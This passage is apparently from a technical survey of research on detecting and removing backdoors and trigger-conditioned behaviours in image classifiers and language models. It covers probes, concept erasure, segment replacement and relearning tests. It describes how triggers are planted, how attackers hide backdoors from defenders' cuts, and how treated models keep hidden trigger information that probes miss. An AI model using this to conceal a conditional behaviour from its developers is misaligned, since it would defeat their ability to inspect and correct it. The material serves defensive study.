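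The test is too strict for a general language model, because almost any capable one fails it, as it does against an unrestricted adversary. When a user writes "Insult me", the original f produces activations that lead g to write an insult. The new segment, f′, can learn to produce those same activations for every prompt. Cutting the network at a different layer doesn't help. If f′ replaces only the first layer, it can still learn to turn every prompt into something like a request for an insult. If it replaces nearly all the layers, it can compute the insult itself and leave g only to turn activations into words.

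*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* addresses a similar difficulty by restricting the descriptions of inputs that a tester may submit. The tester may not submit a description that simply stipulates that the agent wants to kill everyone, because the model could not pass. The equivalent for f′ would be to allow only activations that real prompts without a request for an insult could produce, but nobody has a precise way to describe that set.

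For image classifiers, *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines which other labels the frozen late segment, g, scores relatively highly when it is made to output a given label. Getting g to output a label is not by itself evidence of a backdoor, because a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign has to be able to output all 43 labels. Fu and colleagues reason that the late segment of a backdoored classifier has to give the trigger priority over an image's real content, and that this leaves a slight bias towards the attacker's target label.

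Their method needs neither clean nor triggered images:

1. The defender freezes g and picks a label k. Starting from random activations a, gradient descent searches for activations that minimise CE(g(a), k) + 0.005‖a‖, where CE is the classification error for label k. The defender does this twice and averages the results.
2. After repeating this for every label, the defender feeds each set of activations into g and records the probabilities of all the other labels.
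3. For each label, the defender averages the probability that it receives from the other labels' activations.
4. The score for the whole model is (max − Q3)/(Q3 − Q1), where max is the highest of these averages and Q1 and Q3 are their lower and upper quartiles. It is high when one label stands out.

In one set of examples with ten kinds of object, a clean classifier scored 0.96, one backdoored classifier scored 3.68, and another scored only 0.40. Some labels stand out even in a clean model, for instance because dogs look like cats. If a backdoor makes a second label stand out to a similar degree, the highest average is less exceptional and the score falls. Fu and colleagues therefore use the score's distance from 1.0, a typical score for clean models of this kind, which gives 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60 for the three classifiers.

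The method detected between 73 and 100 percent of backdoored models, depending on the dataset and the type of trigger, when the trigger worked on images of every class, and between 70 and 89 percent when the trigger worked only on images of certain classes. With a single threshold for all the datasets and attacks, it detected 65 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4 percent of clean ones. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a defender who has only one suspicious model, because Fu and colleagues set each threshold using other models that they knew to be clean or backdoored.

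A related method, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), feeds random noise into the late segment instead of running a search, and checks whether the outputs concentrate on one label. The noise has to resemble real activations, so the method draws values between 0 and 1 for most networks whose activations are never negative, and from a bell curve centred on 0 for others.

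Neither method is easy to apply to a language model. Fu and colleagues' method takes about 20 seconds per label on small classifiers. At that rate, checking each of 50,000 tokens would take more than 11 days, even if the language model ran as fast as the classifiers. A larger obstacle is that an insult or a piece of insecure code consists of many tokens, and none of them has to be suspicious by itself.

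### Discarding a segment and retraining it

A developer can also throw away the segment that holds the behaviour and train a new one on clean data. This works only if the discarded segment held the whole behaviour. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) try to ensure this in advance for image classifiers. They assume the defender has a small clean training set and a large one that may contain poisoned images.

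```
stage 1, on the large training set:
    train f, g and a decoder r together so that
        g(f(x)) is the label of image x
        r(f(x)) is a copy of image x

stage 2, on the small clean set:
    discard r
    give g new random weights and freeze f
    train g so that g(f(x)) is the label of image x
```

A trigger is an easy shortcut to the label, and ordinary training may build that shortcut into any layer. The decoder is there to keep it out of f. The decoder needs detailed visual information to reconstruct the image, so f has to keep encoding what the image shows. Nothing constrains g in this way, so the shortcut tends to form there, and the defender discards it in stage 2.

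Wang and colleagues poisoned a dataset so that an almost invisible pattern made the classifier label cars as aeroplanes. Without the decoder, f learned to give cars with the pattern much the same activations as real aeroplanes. The attack still worked 99.99 percent of the time after g was replaced, because the new g, although it was trained without the pattern, had correctly learned to classify such activations as aeroplanes. With the decoder, f gave cars similar activations with or without the pattern, and replacing g reduced the attack success rate to about 0.7 percent. Both steps were necessary, because the attack also worked almost every time when the decoder was used without replacing g.

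Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and fewer on two other datasets. The table shows averages in percent.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, treated | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 98.0 | 4.8 | 88.5 | 82.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 9 | 97.9 | 1.4 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
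| ImageNet-12 (photographs) | 4 | 96.2 | 6.2 | 74.5 | 72.0 |

These averages were better than those of the rival defences tested, although some rivals did better against individual attacks. On CIFAR10, the attack success rate after treatment ranged from 0.02 to 12.7 percent. Some of this is ordinary error, since a clean classifier that mislabels 17 percent of images, with mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, would give the attacker's label about 2 percent of the time. Only three of the ten attacks had success rates below that level, so the others had probably left some trace in f.

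An attacker who knows about the defence could try to put the backdoor into f. Wang and colleagues tested this with an existing attack that targets hidden layers. When it targeted all the layers the defence keeps, the attack worked 91 percent of the time if they replaced g without first using the decoder, and 5 percent of the time with the full method.

The defence reduces accuracy even when there is nothing to remove, from 89.8 to 83.9 percent on unpoisoned CIFAR10 data. Accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has for stage 2. In one test, it was 83 percent with 1,250 clean images and 72 percent with 250. A more serious restriction is that stage 1 has to train the model from scratch on the poisoned data, so a company that has downloaded a finished model cannot use the defence. The dummy backdoor of Iwahana and colleagues, also a kind of bait, can be planted in a finished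 model, but nothing confines it to a segment that the defender could then discard.

*SafeSeek* (2026) searches an already trained language model for the components that carry out a backdoor. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, cutting out a circuit that made up 0.42 percent of the model sharply reduced the attack success rate and left the model's general abilities intact. This resembles replacing a segment, except that the removed components are scattered through the network and the developer puts nothing in their place.

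### Reserving part of every layer

Later work on language models also confines unwanted material to a part that the developer can remove, but does not divide the network between layers. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which weights each training example can change, so that a chosen kind of example affects only a chosen region of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant that reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted material. In one experiment, the reserved part was 1 of 32 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer.

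During training, examples that a classifier has labelled as unwanted change only the reserved weights. The developer temporarily sets those weights to zero for examples labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain examples change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent. Restoring the model's biology knowledge to the normal level took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated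 with a standard unlearning method after training needed only 13 million.

The method still works when some labels are missing, because unlabelled examples of the unwanted material still mostly change the reserved weights. This could help against data poisoning, where a defender may find only some of the poisoned examples. However, Shilov and colleagues removed a language and a field of knowledge, not a backdoor. The defender also has to control training from the start and recognise at least some of the unwanted examples.

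### Where to cut

The right place to cut the network depends on where it detects the condition and where it acts on it. In the Gaperon model, Kulumba and colleagues found that layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token of the prompt. The signal then passes through layers 8 to 30, and layer 31, the last, does most of the conversion to French. A cut anywhere between layers 8 and 30 would therefore leave the detector in f and most of the response in g. Before layer 7, a probe that reads only the last token could miss part of the signal, but one that reads every token could find the trigger words from the start of the network.

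Replacing only the last layer of this model might not remove the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues found that this layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in much the same way, so a new layer trained on ordinary French might also respond to the signal. Nobody has reported trying this replacement. The researchers also warn that other kinds of backdoor may work differently, including those added to a finished model by fine-tuning.

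Fu and colleagues recommend cutting near the middle of a classifier with up to 30 layers and around layer 10 of a larger one. The early segment needs enough layers to recognise the trigger, but a late cut lets an attacker hide the whole backdoor before it. They tested such an attack on a traffic-sign classifier with 22 layers. When the attacker hid the backdoor in the layers before layer 10, and the defender cut there too, the detection rate fell to 44 percent. But the backdoor worked only about 5 percent of the time, because those few layers could not learn it well. When the attacker used more layers, the backdoor extended past the defender's cut, and the detection rate was 79 percent for layers up to 16 and 87 percent for layers up to 22.

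Where the network is cut also determines how much training it takes to replace a segment. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured how hard it is to restore a network after resetting one of its layers. They divided the number of training steps needed to regain a given performance by the number the original training took to reach it. The result depended less on how many weights the layer had than on its type and position. In one game-playing system, early layers were often harder to restore than late ones. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its results to a running total, were easier to restore than others. Language models are usually residual networks, which is encouraging, but Martic and colleagues reset only one layer at a time, in image classifiers and game-playing systems. Replacing half of a language model could take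 far more training.

Wang and colleagues varied the cut in a classifier with 14 layers. The table gives the range over four attacks.

| Layers kept in f | Layers replaced in g | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 96–100% | 88% |
| 11 | 3 | 1–13% | 80–84% |
| 9 | 5 | 0–14% | 74–77% |

Replacing a single layer barely affected the backdoor, probably because one layer is too small to trap it. Replacing five layers removed the backdoor about as well as replacing three, but there was not enough clean data to train all five properly. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy on clean images (the last column), which was highest when a single layer was replaced and the backdoor remained.

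## When hidden information about the condition remains

If the early segment f produces the same distribution of activations for tagged and untagged prompts, the late segment g cannot treat the two kinds differently, whatever its weights are. In practice the two distributions will differ a little, so a developer who probes f needs to know how much that small difference could change g's output.

### From a probe's accuracy to a bound on behaviour

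Let P₁ be the distribution of the activations f(x) on prompts that meet the condition, and P₀ the distribution on prompts that don't. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in the probability they give to any set A of activations:

TV = max over A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A probe that answers yes or no amounts to a choice of A, the set of activations that it labels as tagged. If half the prompts have the tag, its accuracy is

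½ P₁(A) + ½ (1 − P₀(A)) = ½ + ½ (P₁(A) − P₀(A)).

The best possible probe picks the set with the largest gap, so its accuracy is a = ½ + TV/2.

The late segment can itself serve as a probe. Run the rest of the model and guess "tagged" whenever it insults the user. By the same formula, the accuracy of this guess is ½ plus half the difference between the two insult rates. No probe can do better than a, so

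|P(insult | c = 1) − P(insult | c = 0)| ≤ 2a − 1.

If the best possible probe is right 50.5 percent of the time, the insult rates differ by at most 1 percentage point. A million tagged prompts could still produce 10,000 more insults than a million untagged ones. Limiting the difference to 0.1 points requires the best possible probe to be right at most 50.05 percent of the time.

The bound limits only the difference between the insult rates on tagged and untagged prompts. That difference is zero for a model that insults 5 percent of users whether or not the tag is present, so the developer also has to test prompts without the tag. If 3,000 such tests produce no insults, the 3/n rule bounds the insult rate on untagged prompts at 0.1 percent. With a = 50.5 percent, the rate on tagged prompts is then at most 1.1 percent.

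Both rates are also averages over a population of prompts. Suppose 1 percent of prompts ask for code, and a backdoor inserts a secret key into the code whenever one of these prompts has the tag. The average difference is only 1 percentage point, which is compatible with a = 50.5 percent, even though the backdoor works on every tagged coding prompt. Probing the coding prompts separately would expose it, but the developer would have to suspect that code matters.

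For a single known behaviour, testing outputs takes fewer prompts than measuring a probe's accuracy. Finding no insults in about 300 tagged prompts bounds the rate at 1 percent, while measuring one probe's accuracy to within half a percentage point takes about 38,000 prompts. However, a bound on *a* would cover every behaviour at once. It would also cover every possible late segment, including one that a customer fine-tunes later, as long as *f* stays frozen.

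### Why a failed probe does not give the bound

The guarantee requires an upper limit on a, the accuracy of the best possible probe. Training a probe gives only a lower limit, because a better one may exist. In the previous section's example, the tag shifted 100 activations slightly, and a weak probe was right 54 percent of the time. If that were the best possible accuracy, the rates could differ by at most 8 points. But the stronger probe was right 84 percent of the time, so a late segment could make the rates differ by 68 points.

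It is possible to prove an upper limit for a restricted class of probes. Edwards and Storkey show that the best probe in a class bounds the difference in a classifier's output rates, provided the classifier belongs to that class. They also quote a theorem on how far a sample can mislead. With m prompts of each kind, the true difference for the best probe in the class exceeds the measured one by at most

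½ √[(d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the class's VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of labels its members can fit. For linear probes on 4,096 activations, d is 4,097. Even if the best linear probe finds nothing in a million prompts of each kind, the theorem still allows a difference of 12 percentage points. Reducing this to 1 point takes about 200 million prompts of each kind.

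The late segment of a language model is also not a linear probe. For a class containing every network of that segment's size, d is so large that the theorem is useless for any realistic sample. A modest sample is enough if the class contains only g, but the method is then just an output test.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) identified a more basic obstacle for language models. They proved that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations. For any two prompts, the distance between their activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. Since some choices of weights separate the two prompts, randomly chosen initial weights separate them with probability 1, and gradient descent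 preserves this. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

The exact activations therefore determine the prompt, and the prompt determines c(x). The best possible probe is always right, so a is 100 percent and the bound allows any difference. One such probe is a working algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time by running the model on candidate tokens until the activations match. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, describes the remaining difficulty as computing the prompt efficiently.

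The proof does not cover models with rounded numbers, or models in which someone has deliberately given two tokens the same embedding. It also does not show that g can use the information, because two prompts may differ by an amount too small to affect any later layer. So a developer can still test whether g can extract the condition, even though full independence is unattainable for an ordinary language model. A sensible test is to retrain a copy of g to predict c(x). If the copy fails, g probably cannot extract the condition either, but training may have missed weights that would have worked.

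### Other ways for the condition to get through

The probe has to read everything that g reads. In a language model, the layers after the cut can use the activations at every token, so a probe on the last token misses whatever reaches g from other positions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe with a partial view can fail completely. In its example, adapted here to the tag, v is 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 otherwise, and both values are equally likely whether or not the tag is present. One position carries v. Another carries a 1 if exactly one of v and c(x) is 1. A probe on either position alone does no better than guessing, but a probe on both detects the tag every time. A probe can also miss information that reaches g through connections that skip from an early layer past the cut.

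The condition can also affect behaviour through generated text, because f processes the prompt and the reply so far before each new token. A probe trained only on activations from the prompt does not cover those that arise during the reply. Small differences can also accumulate over a reply. If the tag changes the distribution of each next token by a total variation distance of 0.1 percent, the distributions of 200-token replies can differ by up to 20 percent. A model that reasons in writing might write that the tag is present and later use that text to choose its behaviour. Training against such statements may only stop the model from writing them.

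Some conditions are entangled with content that the model needs. Suppose the condition is that the prompt's date falls after a certain year, and users ask whether various events have happened. The correct answer is "yes" for 70 percent of the questions with a late date and 20 percent of those with an early one. A model whose activations are independent of the condition says "yes" equally often in both cases, so it must make mistakes. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state the general bound,

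e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two cases and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Here the error rates add up to at least 50 percent.

Parikh and colleagues removed demographic information from classifiers and measured how much task performance fell. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On a Dutch dataset in which they had widened the gap between two groups, removal lowered the best probe's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52 and the classifier's AUROC on its task from 0.90 to 0.71.

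Requiring the activations to be independent of the condition only among prompts with the same correct answer reduces task performance less, because the model can still use the date where the answer depends on it. On the Dutch data, this version kept the task AUROC at 0.89. However, a probe that did not account for the correct answers still reached 0.68, so a developer who ran only the ordinary probe test would think the removal had largely failed.

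Independence can also disappear when the mix of prompts changes. In another of Parikh and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on two groups with equal shares of positive cases gave positive predictions at rates that differed by only 0.02 between the groups. When they tested it on data with unequal shares, the gap grew to 0.19.

All these tests also need samples from both distributions, so they cannot be used when the condition is something nobody can currently produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Training the probe on the factors of a smaller number would not help, because the network may detect those differently or not at all.

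### Linear concept erasure

A developer can calculate an edit that defeats a whole class of probes, instead of training f to defeat one. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) do this for linear probes, which predict c(x) from a weighted sum of the activations. They prove that, for log-loss and every other convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same with and without the condition.

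One direction of the proof assumes a convex loss. A probe's average loss on tagged prompts is then at least its loss on the average tagged activations, and the same holds for untagged prompts. If the two averages are equal, the probe gives the same answer for both, so always guessing that answer does at least as well as using the probe.

To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces the activations h with

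r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the direction in which the rescaled averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

The guarantee doesn't extend to g, which is nonlinear. Suppose an activation is 0 on every untagged prompt and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, on tagged ones. Its average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE doesn't change it. But a later layer can compute its absolute value, which is 1 with the tag and 0 without it, and insult the user when the value is 1. Even a linear rule that labels a prompt as tagged when the activation is above 0.5 is right 75 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because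 it applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one. A result of "no better than constant" under LEACE therefore doesn't justify setting a = 50 percent in the bound.

Later training can also recover some of the effect. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession from the edited representations. The edit cut the average gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on these representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

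In language models, Belrose and colleagues apply the edit to each layer in order, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. They tested this by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, which a model needs for writing grammatical text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. After the edit, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had a higher error than a baseline that predicts from token frequency alone. Erasing a tag should do much less damage than erasing grammar, but they had not yet tested such narrow concepts. They also conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could carry the concept in encrypted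 form.

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models, using photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "smiling". They tested 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the information to erase.

| Probe after erasure | AUROC for the erased attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to calculate the edit | 0.5 |
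| Linear, tested on new images | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, tested on new images | 0.86–0.90 |

The first row is true by construction, so it is not evidence about the model. For the last row, an AUROC of A implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is 55 percent for A = 0.9. A late segment that used the information as well as this small network did could therefore change its behaviour in more than half of all cases.

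He and colleagues also tested an entangled condition in hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while erasing whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a linear detector's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77. A modified edit, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, brought the detector back to 0.87. It did not hide the tube any better, since the probe's score was almost unchanged.

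### Fresh probes after adversarial training

Experiments on text show why the alternating procedure of the previous section ends by training new probes. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks on tweets to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the author's race (using dialect as a proxy), gender or age from the network's activations, and trained the network to make the adversary's predictions fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 percent, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The table shows such a probe's accuracy in percent.

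| Task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy was 49 percent and the new probe's was 56 percent. Both had the same design and data, so the adversary failed because the network kept adapting to it, even though the information was still there. On a further 166,000 tweets not used in training, accuracy was 59.7 percent. By the bound, a late segment could use this information to make its behaviour differ by at least 19 percentage points depending on the condition.

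Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary's loss term, and several adversaries at once. None of these changes removed the information completely. Five adversaries lowered the new probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its task.

A later paper that Elazar co-wrote, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), cast doubt on part of this. It repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the probes on text from other sources. After adversarial training, the gender probe was right 53.7 percent of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection, but only 48 to 53 percent of the time on other text. Probes for networks without adversarial training also mostly fell to about chance on other sources. Barrett and colleagues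 concluded that the probes had learned accidental patterns in one collection of tweets. They did not repeat the experiments on race.

A probe's success can mislead, as can its failure, because the probe may be detecting an accidental pattern that accompanies the condition. If the condition is a known tag, the developer can avoid this by adding the tag to a randomly chosen half of the prompts, so that the two halves don't differ systematically in any other way. The developer can't randomly assign a condition such as "this prompt comes from a real customer", so a probe for it needs testing on prompts from several sources.

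More recent removal methods also leave information behind. After each removal, Parikh and colleagues trained five new probes of different kinds on data that the removal had not used. On five datasets of personal records, the best methods reduced the strongest probe's AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.58. On two chest X-ray tasks, it fell from 0.98 to about 0.6. No method reached exact independence. At an AUROC of 0.52, behaviour can still differ by at least 2 percentage points, and at 0.6, by at least 11.

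### Probing language models for a trigger

*An experiment on hidden cognition* tests whether a language model keeps track of a trigger after training has removed the behaviour. Each prompt gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a made-up profile of the user and then asked it to explain a topic. The model learned to include the word "surprise" or a related form in its explanation if the profile met a complicated rule. For example, an employed man had to have a doctorate, while a man without a job had to be married. The author chose such a rule because a linear probe was unlikely to predict very accurately whether a profile met it unless the model had computed something close to the rule.

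The author trained linear probes at four stages, each on 1,000 prompts, and tested them on 500 others.

| Stage | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 74% |
| After the model learned the rule | 100% |
| Soon after further training removed the behaviour | about 90% |
| After 10,000 examples of normal answers | about 85% |

About 200 examples of normal answers were enough to stop the behaviour almost completely. The probe's accuracy fell much more slowly and stayed above its starting point even after 50 times as much training. At a probe accuracy of 90 percent, the bound would allow the rates to differ by 80 points or more, but the measured difference was close to zero. The model kept information about the rule that its answers no longer showed, as the toy model does when training lowers w and leaves s(x) unchanged.

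The author nevertheless considered the experiment rather uninformative. The untrained model already represented facts such as the user's gender, which partly predict the rule, so it is unclear what the remaining 85 to 90 percent represents. Invented attributes with no prior meaning would have given a cleaner baseline. The training also used only adapters, and the main probes read a single token position. Nobody tested whether the remaining information made the behaviour easier to restore.

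Another problem with probing for the trigger is that clean models represent triggers too. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried to detect something closer to the behaviour itself, using the backdoored models from the Sleeper Agents experiments. They gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other. They used the resulting direction as a linear probe on the last token of each new prompt. Building the probe required no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

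The probe distinguished prompts that would produce insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. It reacted to coding questions set in 2024, when the backdoor was active, but not to other questions set in the same year, so it detected more than the date. In a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two years.

This comparison is more useful to a developer than a probe for the tag, because a clean model should pass it. But Anthropic's experiments used models whose backdoors still worked, and a treatment could weaken the signal without removing the detector behind it. The signal was also unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and in some layers the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations. Anthropic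 suspects that the signal may be this prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. If so, the same probe might not detect a conditional behaviour that arose naturally.

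## Testing whether the behaviour comes back with retraining

A probe can show that a treated network still represents the condition, but not whether this makes the behaviour easier to restore. Retraining tests this by comparing how long the treated network takes to relearn the behaviour with how long a control that never had it takes to learn it. If the treatment removed the mechanism behind the behaviour, the treated network should learn it no faster than the control.

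### Two relearning curves

In the toy model, suppose that the detector can also learn. Let s(x) = a when the tag "heron-7" is present and 0 otherwise, so a tagged prompt has the score z = −8 + w · a. Training on tagged prompts paired with insults then changes both weights, each in proportion to the other:

w ← w + 0.1 (1 − p) a,  a ← a + 0.1 (1 − p) w,

where p is the current insult rate and 0.1 is the learning rate. The table follows the insult rate on tagged prompts in three networks.

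| Training steps | Suppressed (a = 1, w = 1) | Detector disabled (a = 0, w = 12) | Clean (a = w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.03% |
| 12 | 64% | over 99% | 0.04% |
| 24 | 96% | over 99% | 0.09% |
| 36 | 98% | over 99% | 61% |

The suppressed network passes 50 percent at step 12 and the clean one at step 36. The clean network takes 24 steps to reach about where the suppressed one started. The network with the disabled detector would pass a probe test, but one step of retraining restores the insult.

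Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained each classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. Five published removal methods had brought the attack success rate down to a low level, but it rose again quickly during retraining. For two of the best methods, it returned to about 82 and 85 percent on average. Under the same retraining, the rate stayed low in clean classifiers and in classifiers that had lost the backdoor through training on the real trigger with correct labels. In one set of tests, the average rate for the latter rose only from 1.3 to 2.2 percent.

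Min and colleagues also mixed each treated classifier's weights with the original backdoored weights. With most treatment methods, the attack success rate passed 20 percent once the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mix. When the treatment was training on the real trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored weights made up about 80 percent. A developer who knows the trigger can therefore remove a backdoor much more thoroughly than one who doesn't, at least from image classifiers.

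Two models can give nearly identical outputs and still differ in how fast they learn a removed behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared for multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

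### Making the comparison fair

The number of retraining steps needed to bring the behaviour back depends heavily on how the tester retrains. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest relearning at each point, since a network may relearn much faster at some rates than at others.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in an earlier benchmark, in which forgotten text returned most readily after training on related topics. The benchmark made one pass through each training set, so larger sets produced more updates. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery often peaked earlier. (The Llama replication found that a backdoor's rate can also rise and fall during ordinary training.) When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and took the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage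 of related topics disappeared.

The form of the retraining sentences mattered more than their topic. Yoon and colleagues took a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and tried to make it forget ten of them. They then retrained it either on other questions about those ten, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After one removal method, retraining on other questions about the ten never brought back their names, but retraining on different authors' names did so within a few steps. The ten names couldn't be worked out from those of other authors, so the weights must still have held them. A tester who retrained only on other questions about the ten would have wrongly concluded that their names were gone.

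Treated networks may also differ in their accuracy on the forgotten material before retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing removal methods using saved versions of the models for which this accuracy is nearly the same.

The ideal control is the same model retrained from scratch without the unwanted examples, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. If someone added a backdoor by fine-tuning, using the model from before the fine-tuning as the control takes much less computation, but a company that downloaded the finished model may not have that earlier version.

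### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the need for a relearning time by testing the model on facts that the retraining cannot teach. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another, and splits them into five groups of 157.
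2. The developer applies the removal method to all five groups, written as plain sentences.
3. The tester retrains the model on four of the groups, written as multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, made six passes over the data at each, and kept the best result.
4. The tester measures accuracy on the fifth group.

For example, learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. After retraining on the first four groups, accuracy on the fifth should stay near chance if the removal worked. If the model had only learned to suppress this kind of fact, the retraining should restore accuracy on the fifth group too.

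Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after treatment. Under the strict definition behind the retraining test, the treatment removes the fact if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is 0, meaning that the treated weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different. The test only approximates this definition. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the weights still carry information, which low accuracy does not rule out.

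Deeb and Roger tested three removal methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One increases the model's error on the facts to be forgotten, one disrupts its activations on them, and one trains it on wrong answers. They measured success by

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the treated model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method on three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text). This figure covers only treatments that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. In one series of tests, the facts came back even after much harsher treatment that badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

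The fourth set consisted of random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, these facts came back too. After a reviewer's question, they found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. Once they corrected the data, the recovery rate fell below 35 percent for two of the methods but stayed high for the one that disrupts activations. Guessing among four answers scores 25 percent, and a model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining. The two methods therefore came close to the result expected from complete removal.

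Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. The model may also store random facts separately, so that retraining on some does not bring back the rest. However, retraining did bring back the exact years of historical events, which also seem to have little to do with one another. The corrected result comes from only one dataset, but it matters for conditional behaviours because researchers usually install test backdoors by fine-tuning. A removal method that works on those backdoors may fail on a behaviour that a model learned in pretraining.

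To check that the test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model known to contain them. They trained birthdays into the first half of the layers, then froze that half and trained the second half to give wrong answers about some people but not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent. They expect the test to fail if a network stores each hidden fact in a different place, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others.

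### From facts to triggers

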